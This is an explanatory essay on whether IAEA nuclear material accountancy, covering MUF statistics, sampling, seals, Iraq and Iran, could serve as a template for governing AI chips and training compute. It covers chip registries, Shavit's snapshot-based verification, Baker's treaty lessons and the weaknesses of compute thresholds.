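# Nuclear safeguards and material accountancy as a template for compute governance

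## How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its measures, called safeguards, are built mainly on bookkeeping that outsiders can audit. People who want rules on advanced AI look to safeguards because rival states have accepted such audits since the 1960s, and because AI also depends on a physical input that someone could count.

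That input is the AI chip, a specialised data-centre processor for training and running large AI models. A chip's work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. In the AI version of the scheme, a rule would apply above some amount of training compute (a compute threshold), and a chip registry would take the place of the nuclear ledger.

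### The material balance

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state first declares its material and sends the IAEA the design of every facility that handles it. Full accounting starts after mining, once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, which means raising its share of the fissile isotope U-235.

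The IAEA divides each facility into material balance areas based on the facility's design. Under the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), it must be possible to determine the quantity of material in every transfer into or out of an area, and to take stock of what is inside when necessary. The operator records each transfer by batch, to the gram for plutonium. The operator also takes a physical inventory, usually about once a year, and the state reports the results to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the facility's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements. The IAEA also checks shipments reported by one area or state against receipts reported by another.

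Closing the books over a period gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

(Strictly, "receipts" covers every increase, including plutonium that a reactor has bred, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including radioactive decay and measured waste.)

For items that can be counted, such as the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, MUF should be zero. If 200 assemblies came in and none left, a count of 199 means either a clerical mistake or a missing assembly. Bulk material has to be measured instead. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so its stock sits in tanks and pipes as solution and later as powder. Every weighing and chemical analysis carries some error, so MUF differs from zero even when everybody is honest. It can also be negative, which means the plant appears to have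 gained plutonium.

Measurement error can produce material unaccounted for (MUF) even when nothing has been diverted. The IAEA's expected standard error for closing a material balance is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If that plant begins the year with 50 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 55 kg at the end, its MUF is 5 kg, which is well within the expected measurement error.

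Inspectors choose a level of MUF that triggers an alarm. If nothing is missing, MUF scatters around zero with a standard error of 8 kg, so an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors, about 13 kg, goes off wrongly in 5% of years. If someone removes an amount L, MUF scatters around L instead, and it exceeds 13 kg 95% of the time only if L is another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold. L must therefore be about 3.3 standard errors, or 26 kg, which is enough for more than three bombs. If someone takes 8 kg in a year, the alarm has about a one in four chance of going off.

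If inspectors need stronger evidence before making an accusation, a loss must be larger for them to detect it reliably. The IAEA usually wants a very small chance of a false alarm, and gives 1% as an example. At 1%, the loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time rises to about 32 kg.

The 800 kg plant is realistic. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, described a pilot-scale plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent power-reactor fuel a year. Such fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so the plant handles about 800 kg of plutonium a year. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. Cochran concluded that a state could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium without detection in about a month from a large plant, or in a year from a pilot plant.

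More frequent balances partly address this problem. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps running figures for each vessel and shares them with the IAEA, so inspectors can close a balance far more often than once a year. The pilot plant handles only about 67 kg in a month, so the sudden loss of 8 kg would be hard to miss. Someone who removes small amounts over a long period can still hide the loss within a consistent measurement error, such as a scale that always reads slightly low, because repeating the measurement does not remove the error.

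### Significant quantities and detection goals

The 8 kg figure is a significant quantity: the approximate amount of material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It includes an allowance for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so it is not a critical mass. The IAEA uses these values:

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% U-235)
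- 75 kg of U-235 in low-enriched uranium
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium

The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal bomb parts, pessimistically assuming that the workshops already exist and that the rest of the bomb is ready and tested. The detection goals below are those Cochran quoted from the glossary edition in force in 2005. They applied to states where the IAEA had not been able to rule out undeclared activity.

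| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran found the top row odd because if the metal takes ten days to shape, an inspector who finds it missing after a month has found out too late. He thought ten days was realistic, since by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Strictly following the conversion times would not solve the problem either, because ten days is too short for the IAEA's staff even to write a report, let alone for diplomacy. He added that tight budgets and reluctant member states kept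 inspections less frequent than the goals required.

Cochran also criticized the quantities as too large. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group he worked for, had proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. It estimated that a highly capable state could make a one-kiloton weapon from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium.

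This criticism is stronger for states with more technical skill. In the same NRDC estimates, a state with low technical skill needs 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb. The 8 kg figure, which allows for losses, is reasonably close to that but much too high for a skilled state. Lowering it to 1 kg would make accountancy at bulk plants very difficult, because an inspector would be looking for 1 kg with a standard error of 8 kg.

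### Sampling, seals and cameras

So far, the records have been accurate and the thief has relied on measurement error to hide the loss. He can also empty containers and leave the records unchanged. The records then balance but are false, and inspectors will find out only if they open one of the emptied containers.

They cannot open all of them, so they pick at random. For a group of N similar items, the IAEA's formula for the number to check is

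n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty to get the target amount. Imagine a store of 500 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Stealing 8 kg means emptying four. For an even chance of hitting at least one of the four, inspectors must check 80 cans. For a 90% chance they must check 219.

A thief could instead take 100 g from each of 80 cans. Inspectors would then need to pick only 15 cans at random for a 90% chance of including one that is short. But that can would be short by only 5%, which a quick reading that confirms only that plutonium is present would not reveal. The IAEA therefore splits a sample between rough checks on many items, to find empty ones, and slow, precise measurements on a few, to find small shortfalls. Other tricks on its list include using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material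 from another site for the length of an inspection.

All this measuring is expensive, so inspectors use containment and surveillance to avoid repeating it. Once they have verified a container, they seal it, and at the next visit they only check the seal for tampering. Cameras and sensors serve the same purpose for rooms and doorways. A power reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings, and if its core has stayed under seal since the last inventory, inspectors do not verify the fuel inside until the operator next opens it.

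Seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. This saves a lot of work, but if the record breaks, inspectors know only what was there on the day of the count and have to measure again.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The methods described so far test whether a state's declaration is correct, but a correct declaration can still leave out important facilities, as Iraq's case showed in 1991. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, inspectors mandated by the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme, including uranium enrichment plants at undeclared sites, which better weighing at Tuwaitha would not have found.

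The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform effort called Programme 93+2, to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. Some of its measures fitted within the IAEA's existing legal powers. Others needed each state's consent, so the IAEA's board adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on things the older agreements barely covered, such as uranium mines and the processing of certain nuclear wastes. It must also give inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those holding declared material. The IAEA will conclude that *all* nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if the state has the protocol in force. It first drew that conclusion in 1999.

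In the same decade, inspectors began wiping surfaces with cloth swipes so that laboratories could analyse single dust particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Uranium particles show how far the uranium has been enriched. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quoted at length, wrote that confidence in detecting secret bomb-grade production at declared enrichment plants had improved dramatically since 1995, but he was much less hopeful about undeclared plants. A centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year might cover about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. It also leaks almost nothing, because its machines run under vacuum and a leak mostly pulls air in.

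The protocol is also voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it for good in February 2021.

### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA began to lose track of part of Iran's nuclear program before any bombing. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium, but the IAEA (2025) reported that the removal had caused it to lose continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, and that it would not be able to restore it.

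That ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the remaining 8 kg was an estimate. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

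Nobody outside Iran can now show where the uranium is. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that, as the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its material and would explain them in due time. The IAEA believes that much of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 it reported seeing regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, which cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

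The IAEA has tried to rebuild the account by asking Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information (IAEA, 2026). Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement that month, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's stockpile. The United States and Israel began new attacks on 28 February 2026. Between then and early June, inspectors got into only one site, the Bushehr power station.

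The newest report, dated 13 November 2026, records no progress on the bombed sites. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further strikes on its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also worries that what inspectors learn will leak, a fear that has some basis because its declared sites have been bombed.

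If Iran let the IAEA and all its inspectors back in tomorrow and presented 399 kg, the missing 42 kg would contain one significant quantity. It might be under rubble, have escaped as gas when a bomb hit, or be in a workshop somewhere. If the seals and cameras had stayed in place, inspectors would have some record of what moved and when. Without them, inspectors would have to check Iran's explanation against whatever physical traces they could find.

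### What the IAEA can do about a breach

The IAEA cannot enter a building by force. Its director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors, which can find a state in non-compliance and call on it to remedy the breach. The board can also cut off the IAEA's technical help to the state and report the state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions that bind every country.

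This has partly worked. After the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 deal, and they returned in 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

The second attempt has gone worse. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities at several sites. It referred the case to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged new penalties unlikely, because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto them. The fifteen months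 between the finding and the referral were much longer than the one to three weeks that the IAEA estimates a state with its workshops ready needs to turn a compound of highly enriched uranium into bomb parts.

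## The case for accounting for AI chips in the same way

AI developers build models from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so a state that promised to give up an algorithm could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three to regulate because it comes from physical machines, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and depends on chips that very few companies make.

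Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, usually in one data centre. Such a building can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed.

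The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. To print the circuits, it depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML, makes. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip.

Rules on AI chips for data centres could leave ordinary computing alone. These chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind, according to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

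Sastry and colleagues also explain that they would regulate training, and not only use, because training is much harder to hide. Once a model exists, people can copy its weights (the numbers that make it up) and run each copy on relatively few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy.

Sastry and colleagues' proposal for an international chip registry comes closest to nuclear material accountancy. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could check, and each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to forge. To make unregistered "ghost chips", a state would need a secret factory with near state-of-the-art technology, which is extremely difficult to build. Sastry and colleagues offer the registry as an option to explore, and disagree among themselves about which of their options are desirable.

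### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Mines produce uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train a model that may fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and can lead to useful or harmful products.

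Their diagram pairs chips with uranium as the scarce input, but they correct this in a footnote. Chips correspond to centrifuges because they process the material, which is data, and data centres correspond to enrichment plants.

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so they can be counted like fuel assemblies rather than measured like plutonium in solution. The material unaccounted for (MUF) in a chip ledger should therefore be zero. The IAEA has also kept count of equipment in the past, namely centrifuges in Iran.

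A count of centrifuges shows only what a plant could make. The same machines can produce reactor fuel or, if the operator runs them for longer in a different arrangement, bomb-grade uranium. Likewise, the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to count the chips and check how they had been used.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

Nuclear exporters spread safeguards by making them a condition of sale. In 1974 a group of exporters called the Zangger Committee published lists of nuclear materials and equipment. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) explains, exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards, meaning the supplier will ship it only if safeguards cover the nuclear material that the buyer makes, processes or uses in it. Under the committee's rules, which a United Nations paper sets out, a state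 outside the NPT must also accept safeguards on a re-exported item before receiving it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a larger club of exporters, has its own trigger list. It published its first guidelines in 1978 and added a second set in 1992, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, and the 1992 guidelines cover dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. Each government makes its own licensing decisions. If one refuses a sale, it tells the others so that they can refuse too, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

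A trigger list for chips could work the same way. Exporting governments would license AI chips only to buyers who agreed to register them and let inspectors check their use. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains why both sides might want this. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of high-performance chips to China, partly because it feared buyers would use them to develop weapons or abuse human rights. If the two governments could agree on acceptable uses and verify them, Shavit argues, they might avoid or reverse such bans, and chipmakers might be able to resume sales.

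Chip exporters would also need to get fewer competitors to agree to the same conditions. Sastry and colleagues report that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier. A buyer who dislikes the conditions on a machine tool can try another manufacturer, but only ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

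### What states have accepted before

Export conditions give buyers a reason to accept inspections, but rival powers would also have to accept inspections of each other. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked for evidence on whether they would by reviewing nonproliferation treaties, US agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia to limit nuclear arms, and bans on nuclear tests. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

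Baker identified what states had objected to in nuclear negotiations, then asked which of those objections they would raise again over inspections of AI chips. He considered an obstacle manageable if states had accepted a nuclear agreement despite one at least as serious, and the agreement had worked. He concluded that the main obstacles for AI would be secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent, and that states could make all three manageable if they prepared.

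Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so there is precedent for disclosing the locations of data centres, though states might not want to. States might also fear that inspectors would steal data or software. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States dealt with a similar fear by putting soft covers over the warheads on an opened missile, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. AI inspections would need an equivalent of these covers, which Baker thinks researchers could develop.

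Baker compared the workload of chip inspections with that of the IAEA's existing inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, and fewer with advanced AI chips. By his estimate, IAEA inspectors examine roughly 165,000 items a year, including 25,000 seals. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation that used 100,000 chips for a year, chip inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year, or 580,000 if the violation used only 10,000. Those figures assume 2.5 billion suitable chips in the world, far more than existed.

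Baker also estimated the production lost to inspections. Shutting each nuclear energy facility for two days a year would reduce world output by about 0.002%. For AI chips he got 0.006%, even after assuming that AI chips produced all of the world's output and that checking one chip put 100 out of use for a day. Baker warns that these estimates are extremely rough. They leave out the cost of building verification features into chips and operating those features, which he hopes research can reduce.

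Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, expanded to all of a state's declared facilities, and started looking for undeclared ones only after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered. Early on, according to an IAEA history he quotes, states would have considered short-notice inspections "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". The United States and the Soviet Union likewise allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

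Baker therefore recommends two preparations:

- Researchers should develop ways to check hardware that protect secrets, resist attack and cost an acceptable amount.
- States should set up a limited verification system early, with enough flexibility to expand when the political will appears.

The flexibility matters because the Additional Protocol, which each state had to ratify, took years longer to spread than the reforms the IAEA could adopt by majority vote.

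To show that chip accounting itself is feasible, Baker sketched a scheme with several checks on each way of cheating. He built it mostly from methods that nuclear inspectors already use:

| How a state might cheat | How inspectors could detect it |
| --- | --- |
| Make more chips than it reports | Meters on chipmaking machines, records of material purchases, monitors at factory exits |
| Hide extra machines in a declared factory | Searches, checks of the floor plan for secret rooms, monitoring of machine purchases |
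| Remove chips from a declared data centre | Cameras, and requests to see randomly chosen serial numbers |
| Divert chips in transit | Cameras and GPS devices, and the same random requests at the destination |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspections of the destruction, or a waiting period that leaves the chips obsolete |
| Hide unregistered chips in a declared data centre | Counts in server rooms, cameras in other rooms, searches at the exits |
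| Disable a chip's verification features | Random inspections for tampering, cameras |

Tips from whistleblowers and spies could help with all of these. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips and three against tampering. Some layers would be weaker than their nuclear versions. For example, American and Soviet monitors lived beside each other's missile plants and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but a box of chips is much harder to spot at a gate than a missile.

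Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, but few states have tested those systems, so his history supports only a limited conclusion. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying an Additional Protocol. Baker expects states to accept less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as AI security remains a lower priority. His case also depends on the first preparation, a method for checking chips without exposing secrets, for which he relies on Shavit.

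### Checking what a chip has done

In Shavit's scheme, a Prover must show that it followed a rule, and a Verifier checks whether it did. The Prover could be a company dealing with its own government or a state dealing with a rival. Shavit assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear to comply.

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips. Training keeps changing the weights, so the piece in each chip's memory reflects all the training up to that moment. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) briefly freezes the chip at random times and copies that piece. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce. The Prover stores the copy, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing must be random, or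 the Prover could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

A snapshot alone does not show how the Prover trained the model, so the Prover must also keep a training transcript containing the training settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights saved during training. For every snapshot that inspectors find, the Prover must supply a transcript that would reproduce it.

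The Verifier picks a few stretches of training between saved copies, reruns them, and checks that each one ends close to the next saved copy. Rerunning all of the training would take as much compute as the original run. The match can't be exact because small hardware variations make even faithful reruns drift apart. The reruns happen on a cluster of chips that both parties trust and that has no outside connection, so the Verifier never sees the data or the weights. The same cluster can then check the transcript against the rule, for example by adding up the training compute or testing the finished model's abilities.

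The Verifier also needs a directory of who owns each chip, because otherwise the Prover could train on chips it kept secret. Shavit would start the directory at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. If chips went missing on the way to their final owner, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

Inspectors would choose chips from this directory at random. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering, at the data centre or at a neutral site. Shavit wants physical inspections because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but doing so usually leaves visible damage.

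### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

**s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T**

- s is the number of chips inspected per period.
- p is the desired chance of catching the forbidden run.
- H is the compute threshold, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the training run, in days.
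- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period, in days.

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could do the run in time, and dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. The logarithms turn the combined chance for one chip into the number of chips needed.

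Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the forbidden run takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so finishing in 30 days takes at least 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1), 95% of those chips will hold at least one after 30 days. For a 90% chance of finding such a snapshot, with T and Tm both 30 days, inspectors must check about 62 chips a month, or 758 a year. (Shavit's table has 771, which matches the formula if ln(1 − x) is approximated as −x.) The IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives almost the same answer, 63 a month.

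Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Inspectors would have to check about 1,255 chips a month to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP in a worldwide stock of 20 million H100-equivalents (an illustrative figure). Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 15 inspectors would be enough.

His own worldwide estimate is for a smaller run of about 10^25 FLOP, hidden among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting it would take about 232 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

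A cheater would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would get more chances to find the chips. In the 100,000-chip example, extending the run from one month to ten lowers the chance of detection only slightly, from 90% to about 89.6%. Spreading the run over more chips raises that chance.

The formula's 90% figure applies only to runs that reach at least twice H, because a snapshot from before the run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation. The Prover could still have stopped in time. To catch smaller violations as reliably, the Verifier would have to halve H, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

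### What Shavit left unsolved

By these estimates, the main difficulty is forgery rather than the number of inspectors. The inspections work only if a Prover cannot forge a transcript, and Shavit had no proven way to prevent that. His method builds on "proof of learning", which computer scientists designed to let a developer prove it had trained a disputed model. Other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's version, "proof of training transcript", has to withstand a stronger forger, who knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than the training cost.

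One partial defence is to make the Prover log a hash of its settings and data before training starts. The Prover then could not design a false history to fit a snapshot, because the snapshot would not exist yet. But Shavit did not see how to extend this to forms of reinforcement learning in which the training data does not exist in advance.

The Verifier also has to trust the chips. A state could work with a chipmaker to hide a firmware back door that turns off the logging. Publishing the designs of the security hardware would help rivals check it, but Shavit leaves the wider problem of sabotage in the supply chain open. By 2023, companies had also sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them.

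Finally, scientists use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this from training on the chip itself. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. If the owner of the 100,000 H100s could exempt 4% of them, it could do the entire forbidden run on those chips.

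## The case that compute is too unlike fissile material

Even if researchers solved every problem that Shavit left open, inspectors would still need to know how much compute to look for. The IAEA looks for 8 kg of plutonium because physics sets a minimum for a bomb. A skilled bomb-maker needs less than an unskilled one, but nobody expects the 8 kg figure to fall to 250 g within two years, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability might fall that fast.

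### No fixed dangerous amount

Legislators have set compute thresholds, although nobody has shown that danger begins at them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. These figures reflect the size of the largest models when the rules were being drafted. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes 10^26 FLOP as larger than any training run up to that time and puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25.

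The compute needed to train a model to a given standard can fall quickly. In one public contest, contestants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard on eight H100 chips. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that they cut the training time 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026. Some of that came from keeping the chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. If the operations needed to train large models had fallen 31-fold, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would have needed about 3 × 10^24 by March 2026, less than a third of the EU threshold.

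Tiny models are a poor guide to large ones, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. This slightly favours the regulator, because someone training in secret on a few chips would miss part of these methods' benefit.

The best recent data on large models come from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after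 that, seven times faster.

This does not mean that algorithms improved seven times faster, because more compute also lowers the loss. A model that improved through more compute would still cross a compute threshold. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of research at once, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If that is right, extrapolating the steep part of the curve would be a mistake.

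Pretraining is also only part of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's data that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

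SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute, but the total then mixes operations that add very different amounts of capability. It also leaves out computation at the time of use, even though a finished model often does better if it reasons at length or makes several attempts.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on most of its measures sped up at about the time developers expanded both reinforcement learning and inference compute. The two expansions came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

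Inspectors also have to check more chips as the compute needed to train a given model falls. In the earlier example, they had to check 62 of 100,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If a cheater could train the same model with a tenth of the compute, inspectors would have to check about 633 a month. If the compute needed fell 31-fold, they would have to check nearly 2,000 a month, which would take about 24 inspectors working year-round for just one owner.

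Belfield answers that a threshold only has to select which models to examine. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may have stolen it or used it to do harm. But they can estimate the training compute beforehand, so a regulator can require a risk assessment before training starts and use later tests to determine whether the model is dangerous. A threshold used this way can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong.

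Governments can also revise the threshold. The European Commission has the power to change the EU figure, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year. Whether they should raise or lower it is less clear. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it still covers only a few leading systems. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability is falling, that is a reason to lower it. A threshold that rises with the leading models will cover the first model with a new capability but not the models that match it two years later using less compute.

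In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare models by a different measure, perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Each developer would agree not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks this is much better than using compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

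Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that limits on pretraining would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Compute is also easier than perplexity for an outside inspector to check. The inspector can calculate a ceiling on training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the time available, without access to the model. Checking perplexity requires that access and a test that is fair to models built in different ways.

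### Copied weights, civilian users and private owners

Material accountancy is designed to reveal missing material, such as the 8 kg shortfall left when a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium. Copying a model's weights creates no shortfall, because the original stays where it was. The chip ledger would still balance, since every chip would be in its rack, even though a second party would have the model.

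According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sastry and colleagues concede that the release of trained weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Some developers publish their weights, and others could have them stolen. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

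Still, somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and training depends on physical equipment, as Belfield replies to critics who call AI intangible software. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot stockpile them and then ignore the supplier. Controlling chips could therefore delay a capability and limit who builds it first.

How long the delay lasts depends on algorithmic progress. Suppose export rules leave a state with a hundredth of the compute that trained today's leading model. If the compute needed for that model halves every year, the state can match it in six to seven years. If it halves every four and a half months, as in the small-model contest, the delay is about two and a half years. There is no delay if someone publishes or steals the weights.

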